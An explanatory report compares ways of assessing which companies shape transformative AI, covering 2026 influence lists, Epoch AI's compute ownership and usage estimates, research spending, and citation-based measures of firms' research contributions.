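# How to assess which firms shape the development and governance of transformative AI

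## What it means for a firm to shape transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it comes, companies will have greatly influenced what it is like, because they train the models, own the data centres, release the results to users and bargain with governments over the rules. Magazines, research institutes and investors try to identify which of these companies matter most, but they reach different answers, mostly because they measure different things.

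### Three lists from 2026

In April 2026 TIME magazine named ByteDance, Amazon, Zhipu AI, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba, Mistral AI and Hugging Face as the ten most influential AI companies, according to the technology news site TechNode. On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Counting hardware gives a third list. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

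| Where the company appears | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three lists | Google (as Alphabet in the magazine's ten), Meta |
| Magazine's ten and accord | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Magazine's ten and chip owners | Amazon |
| Magazine's ten only | Alibaba, ByteDance, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI |
| Accord only | Nvidia, xAI |
| Chip owners only | Microsoft, Oracle |

That makes fourteen companies, of which two are on every list and nine are on just one.

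TIME's editors were judging overall impact. For a wider list of 100 companies published the same week, TIME (2026) collected nominations and polled its own journalists and outside experts. The year before, TIME had written that no single data point or financial metric earns a company its place. The list of ten AI companies is one of twenty sector lists that accompanied the 100, according to Alibaba's (2026) announcement of its own inclusion.

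Time chose the companies on its 2026 list of the ten most influential in AI for very different reasons. It included OpenAI for its reach, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT each week, and Amazon for a computing cluster with nearly 500,000 of its own chips, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Time назвал десять самых влиятельных организаций в сфере ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). It included Zhipu for showing that a company can do without Western chips, according to am730's *時代雜誌公布十大最具影響力AI企業 美國6間、中國3間企業上榜*, a Hong Kong report. These reasons can't be compared on a common scale. Nvidia is not among the ten but does appear in the wider list of 100, so the editors may have filed it under another sector.

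The accord records which companies agreed to it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported, so their companies' absence is not evidence about their size. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitments as concerning internal controls, audits and board oversight. They are meant for companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models, yet Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, also signed. ByteDance, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, were unlikely to be included in an agreement with an American president.

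OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the chip count because, as Epoch AI notes, they rent almost all their computing power from the big data-centre owners. Epoch AI's ownership data groups Chinese buyers under "Chinese customers", which makes it hard to compare Alibaba with Oracle.

Each list is reasonable for its original purpose but can mislead readers who use it for another. For example, Oracle owns more chips than Anthropic, but a ranking by chip ownership would be a very poor guide to whose research to read.

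### Kinds of firm

The main terms for classifying firms in this field are frontier developer, platform company and hyperscaler. A frontier developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are clear examples. A platform company owns widely used products or infrastructure through which AI reaches users, such as an operating system, a search engine, a social network or a cloud service. A hyperscaler is one of the largest owners of data centres. In the United States, the hyperscalers are the five companies in the chip count: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which are large cloud providers, and Meta. Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's use of the term in its earnings commentary the same way.

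These categories overlap, and they leave gaps. Google is a frontier developer, a platform company and a hyperscaler. Apple owns one of the main routes by which AI reaches people, the iPhone and its operating system, but it is neither a hyperscaler nor a frontier developer. Nvidia fits none of the definitions well, although both frontier developers and hyperscalers buy its chips. Hugging Face is also hard to classify. It runs a site where developers share models, many of them with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A list of the leading frontier developers, platform companies and hyperscalers would probably miss both Nvidia and Hugging Face, and omitting Nvidia, at least, would be a serious mistake.

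"At or near the best" is also ambiguous. On an index of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai), matches the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Zhipu is therefore a frontier developer if "near" means within a year, but not if it means within a month. A strict reading can remove every Chinese firm from a table, so an assessor should state in advance how long a lag still counts as "near".

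### Influence, capacity and power

A firm can influence the development of AI, its governance, or both. Development influence is a firm's effect on which AI systems get built, when, and with what properties. Governance influence is its effect on the laws, standards, agreements and norms under which people build and use AI. When Zhipu trained a competitive model entirely on Huawei processors, it changed what other companies could think feasible, whether or not any law changed. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which governments might later write into law. This work could affect governance considerably even if it changes no models this year.

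In practice, development and governance overlap when a company releases a system. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Where no law covers a release, the company's decision serves as the rule. Chesterman adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves, so a table of only firms leaves out some of the strongest actors.

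A firm's capacity to act also differs from what it has done. Chip ownership measures capacity, but it doesn't show whether the owner trains a new model on the chips, uses them to recommend videos or rents them to a competitor. Signing a commitment is something a firm has done, though it may require little of the firm.

Political theorists have argued for decades about what it means to have power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. In the enlarged 2005 edition, he conceded that he had treated power too much as something people exercise, when it is a capacity they may never need to use.

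The most visible dimension is winning decisions, which an observer can assess by finding an open conflict and seeing who prevails. International Business Times' *TIME Reveals 2026 List of the 100 Most Influential People in AI* reports that Elon Musk's long lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, ended in dismissal in May 2026. OpenAI got its way, although a court result reflects the law and the quality of the case as well as the winner's power.

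Power also works by keeping matters off the agenda, so that no contest takes place. The White House accord may be an example. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, with no licence required to train large models. Attributing that omission to the companies would require evidence that somebody wanted licensing discussed and that the companies prevented it. Trump has backed rapid AI development throughout, so the omission may have been his own preference. Chesterman remarks that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. To an outsider, agenda control and honest disagreement about details would both look like this.

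Lukes's most disputed dimension of power is shaping what people want so that they never form an objection. Sam Jacobs, editor in chief of TIME, found that the magazine's 2026 companies shared "the power of narrative", the ability to set out a vision and repeat it until others catch up. A developer that persuades the public that ever more capable AI is inevitable and welcome will meet less resistance to building it. This kind of influence is hard to prove because people may want the product for their own reasons, and Lukes's critics have long asked how an observer could know what someone would have wanted otherwise.

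In *States and Markets* (1988), the international political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, the power to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do, from structural power, the power to shape the frameworks within which others have to operate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies her idea to AI and places structural power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms. The article is a conceptual synthesis that tests no hypothesis, so it suggests where to look for structural power but doesn't prove anything about a particular company.

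A developer that rents nearly all of its computing power plans its training runs around what its suppliers have built, at prices it has to negotiate with them. The suppliers can shape its plans without giving it orders. Strange's concept of structural power covers this influence, which a record of won and lost disputes would miss. It also helps explain how Oracle can matter to the future of AI even though accounts of AI research rarely mention it.

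### Which body counts as the firm

All of this depends on what counts as "the firm". Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's leading models, appears on none of the three lists under its own name. TIME chose Alphabet, and a passage quoted in Google's *Alphabet is one of TIME's 100 most influential companies of 2026* (2026) credits custom chips, the cloud business, YouTube and AI research together. The choice of unit makes little difference when assessing research, because most of the relevant work happens in the laboratory. It matters much more when assessing computing power. Epoch AI found that Google held more than any other owner at the end of 2025, so an assessor who ranks by chips would put Alphabet first but would not rank DeepMind at all if it were treated as a separate firm.

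How xAI should be assessed depends on the date. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. Musk then merged it into SpaceX, took the combined company public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion and renamed the subsidiary SpaceXAI, International Business Times reported. SpaceX's valuation was about twice the $852 billion that OpenAI was valued at in its March funding round, but it also covers rockets and satellites, and few people would take it as evidence that SpaceXAI has twice OpenAI's influence on AI.

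OpenAI's ties to Amazon raise the question of whether to count a firm and its investor together. According to ETC Journal's *The Global AI Power-12* (2026), a second-hand account, Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI and Amazon each appear on two of the three lists, but as one bloc they appear on all three, as Google and Meta do. Treating them as a bloc is hard to defend when assessing governance, because OpenAI's president signed the accord on 29 September and Amazon's founder, at the same meeting, did not. It makes more sense when assessing who can supply the next training run.

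Better data can ease part of the problem. In September, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing power that five frontier developers use, separately from its ownership figures (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). OpenAI, for example, appears in a ranking of users but not in a ranking of owners.

A workable rule is to pick the body that makes the decision under study, and to name it. The laboratory's leadership often decides when to release a model, while the parent company's board decides whether to spend another $20 billion on data centres. The same rule should apply to every company in the comparison. Comparing the whole of Alphabet with OpenAI alone is fair only to the extent that Alphabet can decide internally how to use its chips and products, while OpenAI has to obtain the equivalent by contract.

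### Who needs an assessment

A regulator wants to know which companies a rule has to bind. For this purpose, a firm's capacity matters more than its track record, because the rule has to cover the firm that could cause harm next year. The unit of assessment has to be a legal entity that can receive an order or pay a fine.

Researchers choosing an employer face a different problem, because they care about what one more person would change. Chip counts don't help much with that, but Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI may help somewhat. A researcher who would rather persuade a company than join it needs to know who makes the decision, which can be unclear from outside. For example, the magazine's 2026 list of influential people in AI has a single joint entry for OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen.

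Funders divide into investors and grant-makers. Investors look for growth, and their lists reflect it. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking by a newsletter and a venture capital firm, put Anthropic first based on revenue, valuation, market share, people and culture. It covers only private companies, which excludes Google, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic expected to list its shares the following week, which would make it ineligible too without changing how influential its models are. Such a ranking would be of little use to a charitable foundation, which would want to know where a grant might change what a company does. A grant may have the least effect on the fastest-growing company.

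Members of the public mostly want to know which firms' products affect their lives and which firms to hold responsible. Lists also serve as publicity aimed at them. Alibaba and Google both announced their places on the magazine's lists, and in May a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the three Chinese names among the AI ten. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that Chinese companies and products often appear in major international AI rankings and that this reflects the country's progress in independent innovation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

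## Compute and research investment

Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, is the most common measure of a firm's capacity in AI. Every frontier developer needs it for research, training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Outsiders can also estimate a firm's compute fairly well, because chip makers report their revenue and large data centres are hard to hide. Good researchers may matter as much, but a company's accounts don't show how good its researchers are.

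The H100, which Nvidia launched in late 2022, has become the standard unit for measuring AI computing capacity. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip the company designs itself, can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, and less accurate for other work.

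Compute measures only capacity. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet Zhipu is only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

### Spending, owning, renting and using

Rankings by "compute" can be based on any of four quantities. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a firm spends in a given period on long-lived assets, including land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Chips owned are the stock a firm holds on a particular date. Chips rented are capacity that a firm pays another owner to use. Chips used for frontier AI are the part of a firm's owned and rented capacity that its AI lab can use.

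The firm that owns computing capacity can be different from the firm that uses it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These chips count towards SpaceX's total in a ranking by ownership and Anthropic's in a ranking by use, so adding the two rankings together would count them twice.

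Some firms both own computing capacity and rent it from others. Meta owns a large amount and has also signed contracts to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

Capital spending is the easiest of the four measures to look up, but it is a poor guide to the others. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, by Epoch AI's count, while Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its money went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google ranked third in spending but first in chips owned, partly because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, on which it spent only about $12–13 billion. Because Oracle leases its buildings,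 the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to computing equipment, so each dollar buys more chips than a dollar of Amazon's capital spending does.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI starts with the sellers. It uses the revenue that Nvidia and other chip makers report, along with estimated prices, to work out how many chips of each type they sold. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia doesn't consistently break its sales down by chip, so this step relies on remarks in Nvidia's earnings commentary about which generation was selling.

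The next step is to estimate each buyer's share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it has changed which companies it counts in that group. For most of 2025 the group was Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter ending January 2026 it also included Meta, and the five companies accounted for "slightly over 50%" of that revenue.

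Analysts then estimate each company's share of the total. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Bloomberg's analysts reached similar proportions from revenue. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates and attributed about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

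Epoch AI checks these shares against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending's growth. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

A smaller adjustment accounts for bulk discounts. Suppose the hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of Nvidia's chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else. Each dollar then buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If *h* is about one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, they get roughly 3–6% more chips than their share of Nvidia's revenue implies.

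Other chips are simpler to assign. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range around each estimate. The split for 2025 is probably the weakest part, because the analysts' figures mostly describe 2024 and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power the following year. For Oracle, Epoch AI started from only one analyst's estimate.

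Google had by far the most computing capacity at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. CoreWeave, which appears on none of the three lists in the previous section, owned about 850,000, more than xAI's 550,000.

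### Why the published shares differ

An Epoch AI newsletter put the five hyperscalers' combined share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. A later Epoch AI chart put it at 71%, up from 63%.

A correction probably explains the gap. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by failing to subtract them from its "Other" category. The error inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million would raise the share represented by 14.2 million from 68% to 71%. However, Epoch AI's announcement of the data, dated nine days before the correction, already gives the share as "over 70%", though the text may have been updated since.

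Other revisions have been much larger. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% after experts advised that Google had moved to newer chips faster than Epoch had assumed. In March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed some volumes. If the TPU revision is wrong, Google's estimated total would fall by about a million H100-equivalents, leaving it only modestly ahead of Microsoft. Google probably ranks first, but the size of its lead is less certain.

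China's 5% share is also uncertain. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise the share to between 7% and 13%. The 5% also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How much compute the labs use

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* roughly estimated how much compute five frontier developers use, rather than how much they own. Epoch AI refined the estimates in September. "Use" here means the capacity a lab has available for research, training and inference (running finished models for users), including idle capacity.

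OpenAI's compute is the best documented. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Estimating computing capacity from power requires a guess about which chips OpenAI had. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal about 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI had a mixture, and Epoch AI estimated that it equalled about 1.7 million H100s, assuming that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time.

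This estimate can be checked against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that by plausible rental prices gives about 1.6 million. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, and if they do, the true figure could be up to 30% lower.

Anthropic's figure comes from a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. The figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by using Amazon's and Google's chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic,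 held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic is plausible.

Epoch AI could estimate xAI's compute by adding up its known data centers. The two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and rented capacity probably added tens of thousands more.

Estimating DeepMind's share of Google's compute requires more guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half still serves DeepMind, because businesses use its Gemini models through the cloud, while some of the other half runs advertising and search. In the September version, Epoch AI estimated that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. That comes to 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million.

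About 1.7 million of Meta's H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI assigned roughly half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, and the rest to recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls its range for this split "vibe-sy". Rented chips may have added about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Owned by the lab or its parent, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Used by the lab (median) | 90% range for use |
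|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | About 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | About 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Google thus owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but DeepMind may not have had more available than OpenAI did. The two are about equally likely to have had more. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI if its share of Google's running fleet was 51% instead of 46%. Epoch AI's rougher figures from May, a little under half of 4 million, would have put DeepMind slightly ahead. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that about 40% of Google's compute goes to DeepMind's training alone. If that is right, DeepMind probably ranked first once the compute for its products is included, though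 Epoch AI notes that the estimate is hard to reconcile with half of the compute going to the cloud business.

Epoch AI's total for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI doesn't control. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Epoch AI does include the equivalent chips for Anthropic, since Anthropic pays for them. Both choices follow the companies' accounts, but they make the two labs' totals less comparable than they appear in the table.

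The 5 million figure is still somewhat relevant to assessing capacity, because Google can move chips to DeepMind from its other businesses. However, it has promised some of its chips to cloud customers, and taking chips from advertising would hurt the business that pays for them.

### The gap between sale and operation

A chip counts as sold when its maker books the revenue, but it may then spend months in a server factory or a half-finished building. In early 2025 CoreWeave said its installations took about three months, and by the end of that year they took weeks. Overheating in Nvidia's new racks also delayed many installations in early 2025.

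The delay between sale and installation matters because chip sales are growing so fast. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The length of the delay greatly changes OpenAI's share of the world's running chips but hardly changes its total, which comes from data centres already in operation.

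| Assumed delay | World total running | OpenAI's share | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 9% | 18% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 11% | 22% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 15% | 30% |

The estimates for Google and Meta, by contrast, start from chips purchased, so a longer delay shrinks their running fleets along with the world total and leaves their shares roughly unchanged. In May, Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind and Meta's lab together accounted for about 15% of world compute. The five labs together therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Dividing the September medians by the 12 million in the bottom row would give slightly more than half, but that would assume a short delay for Google and Meta and a long one for everyone else.

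The rest of the world's AI chips were used for other work, such as recommending videos, running open-weight models, generating images and serving smaller developers. An assessor who counts all AI compute as frontier AI compute would misclassify more than half of it.

### Research budgets

Compute is the largest cost for the few AI developers whose accounts are visible. It took 57–70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. At Zhipu, compute for research and training alone made up 58% of spending in the first half of that year. Non-compute spending covers pay and other costs, which Epoch AI couldn't separate for Anthropic.

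An assessment based on chips alone would miss what firms spend on researchers and data. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, of which about $8 billion went to compute and about $11 billion to researchers' pay, data and other costs. Recruitment can also be expensive. In 2025, Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a data company, and offered other leading researchers very large pay packages.

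How much research a firm can do also depends on how it splits its compute between research and serving users. Two firms with equal compute can differ greatly in research capacity, particularly if one has to serve far more customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025, after giving research and training the larger share in 2024. The final training run of a new model usually uses less than half of the research compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it has found the same pattern at other labs.

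Google's accounts allow a rough comparison with OpenAI. Alphabet reports a cost, "Alphabet-level activities", which it says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. This rose from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's research spending that year. The figure also includes philanthropy, legal costs and fines, so the AI part is smaller. But Google pays less for its computing. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU costs it under $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company. These figures suggest that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, compared with about 900,000 at OpenAI. DeepMind may well have led on research compute, even if OpenAI led overall.

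### Why company-wide totals mislead

Platform companies spend on many things that have little to do with transformative AI. Alphabet also develops maps, translation and self-driving cars, so its total research budget covers far more than DeepMind. SpaceX's AI division includes the social network X, so its reported AI research spending of $1.2 billion in 2024 is only an upper limit on xAI's research spending that year.

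A firm's total capital spending is weak evidence of how much it invests in generative AI, as Meta's case shows. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems, rather than to generative AI. It eventually spent $72 billion, which would leave less than $36 billion for generative AI. Even that ceiling is uncertain, because Meta made the forecast before its summer of recruitment. The forecast also leaves unclear how Meta divided its AI chips between recommenders and generative AI. In one Epoch AI scenario, AI of all kinds takes 70% of capex and the core business takes 51%. If the 30% not spent on AI all belongs to the core business, recommenders account for 21% of capex, or 30% of the AI spending. Under other assumptions, recommenders could take most of the AI spending.

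This assessment leaves out recommenders because a firm can spend billions on predicting which video someone will watch next without getting much closer to AI that transforms society. A reasonable objection is that Meta's newest recommenders use the same basic architecture as language models and run on thousands of chips, so some of the engineering may carry over.

Capital spending (capex) understates how much computing firms use if they rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing mostly as a running cost, so a ranking by capex would place them near the bottom. Such a ranking would also give firms credit for data centres that aren't finished. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' planned AI capex for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and noted that some of it would go to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems.

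### What changed during 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for individual labs stop at December 2025, and spending has changed considerably since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend about $50 billion in 2026, so the spending gap between the two has narrowed considerably.

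The gap in chips may not have narrowed as much. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $6 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly four times the rate on long contracts in 2025. The share of Colossus 2 must bring the true price below that, but Anthropic may still be paying a large premium to get capacity quickly.

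By contrast, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but the Anthropic deal left only about 1.1 million for its own lab. A contract to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100s, reduces that further unless new buildings make up for it.

Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs and sells the finished chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. That is twice as much as in the second quarter and equal to 40% of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Not all of these were for Google. Anthropic had placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that shipments for Anthropic were increasing. Tan had earlier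 spoken of a gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is about 1.4 million, more than Anthropic's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025. If Anthropic ends up owning these chips, as Epoch AI expects, it will no longer rent almost all the computing power it uses, and assigning every TPU to Google will overstate what Google owns.

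## Research contribution and technical lead

A firm with plenty of compute can use it to shape AI by coming up with ideas that other developers adopt or by building the best system of the day. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Six years later, the largest known training run was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen's *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new for the paper's publication counts, but the paper estimated that Anthropic's Claude 2 was the third-largest training run at that point.

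A published idea changes what every developer can build, including the author's competitors. A firm with the best system, by contrast, controls access to the newest capabilities, but only while its lead lasts.

### Papers, citations and training runs

Cottier and colleagues made an early attempt to compare AI companies on several measures of research. They chose 25 companies by combining a score for highly cited papers with a score for notable AI systems, then dropped two that had qualified because of a single outlier. Their dataset contained 66,175 AI and machine learning papers from January 2010 to June 2023, taken from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. To avoid favouring older papers, they counted only the citations a paper received in its year of publication and the three years after.

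| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |

Google and Microsoft received the most citations in total, but OpenAI and DeepMind received far more per publishing author. OpenAI received 96 citations per author each year, DeepMind 47 and Microsoft 26.

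Most Chinese companies received fewer citations per author than the American leaders. Huawei and Tencent received far fewer, although they ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers. SenseTime was an exception, with 37 citations per author. Tencent rose from under 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 to over 30 in 2017–2023, about level with Microsoft. A lot of Chinese research appears in places that OpenAlex doesn't cover, so the comparison probably understates Chinese companies' contribution.

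Training runs can be compared by the estimated total number of arithmetic operations they used. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, Google's PaLM 2 about 7 × 10²⁴ and Claude 2 about 4 × 10²⁴. Google's largest run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, while OpenAI's and Meta's each grew about a million-fold in six. Meta never held the record for the largest run. It came closest in May 2022, when its largest run was a sixth the size of the leader's.

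Errors in the OpenAlex catalogue mattered most for OpenAI, because it had so few papers. OpenAlex credited it with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous image-recognition paper, because Ilya Sutskever, one of the authors, had since joined the company. That reprint had 18,199 citations, almost as many as OpenAI's corrected total of about 20,000. OpenAlex also failed to credit OpenAI with the GPT-3 paper. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint and added 82 missing papers. The additions cut OpenAI's citations per author from 163 to 96, but it still came first.

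### Whose ideas other developers adopted

Cottier and colleagues measured contribution most directly by counting adopted techniques. They listed the techniques described in a survey of large language models, traced each one to the earliest paper that introduced it, and checked which ones appeared in the ten largest language models with public documentation. Companies had originated 26 of the techniques these models used.

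| Company | Innovations originated | Times adopted in the ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Developers adopted Google's innovations most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. Google led because it produced more innovations. The average number of adoptions per innovation, shown in the last column, was about the same for both companies.

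These counts depend on debatable choices, described in the study itself as "somewhat arbitrary". The 2017 Transformer paper accounts for three of the 26 innovations, because the list has separate entries for the general design, one variant of it and its method of tracking word order. Removing a single entry, the use of examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. The count also leaves out ideas that came only from universities, such as the Adam optimiser, a widely used training method.

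A bigger problem is that the count left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. All three were large enough to qualify, but their developers had published too little about how they worked. None of the ten models came from OpenAI. The count therefore shows which ideas spread among developers who still described their methods, and the developer with the largest training run was no longer one of them.

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, used similar data, but mainly to compare companies with universities. Their data came from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of more than 260 million publications. Universities still produced the vast majority of AI papers, but papers with a company author received significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. The score used to measure online attention gives newspaper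 articles more weight than blog posts, and blog posts more weight than tweets.

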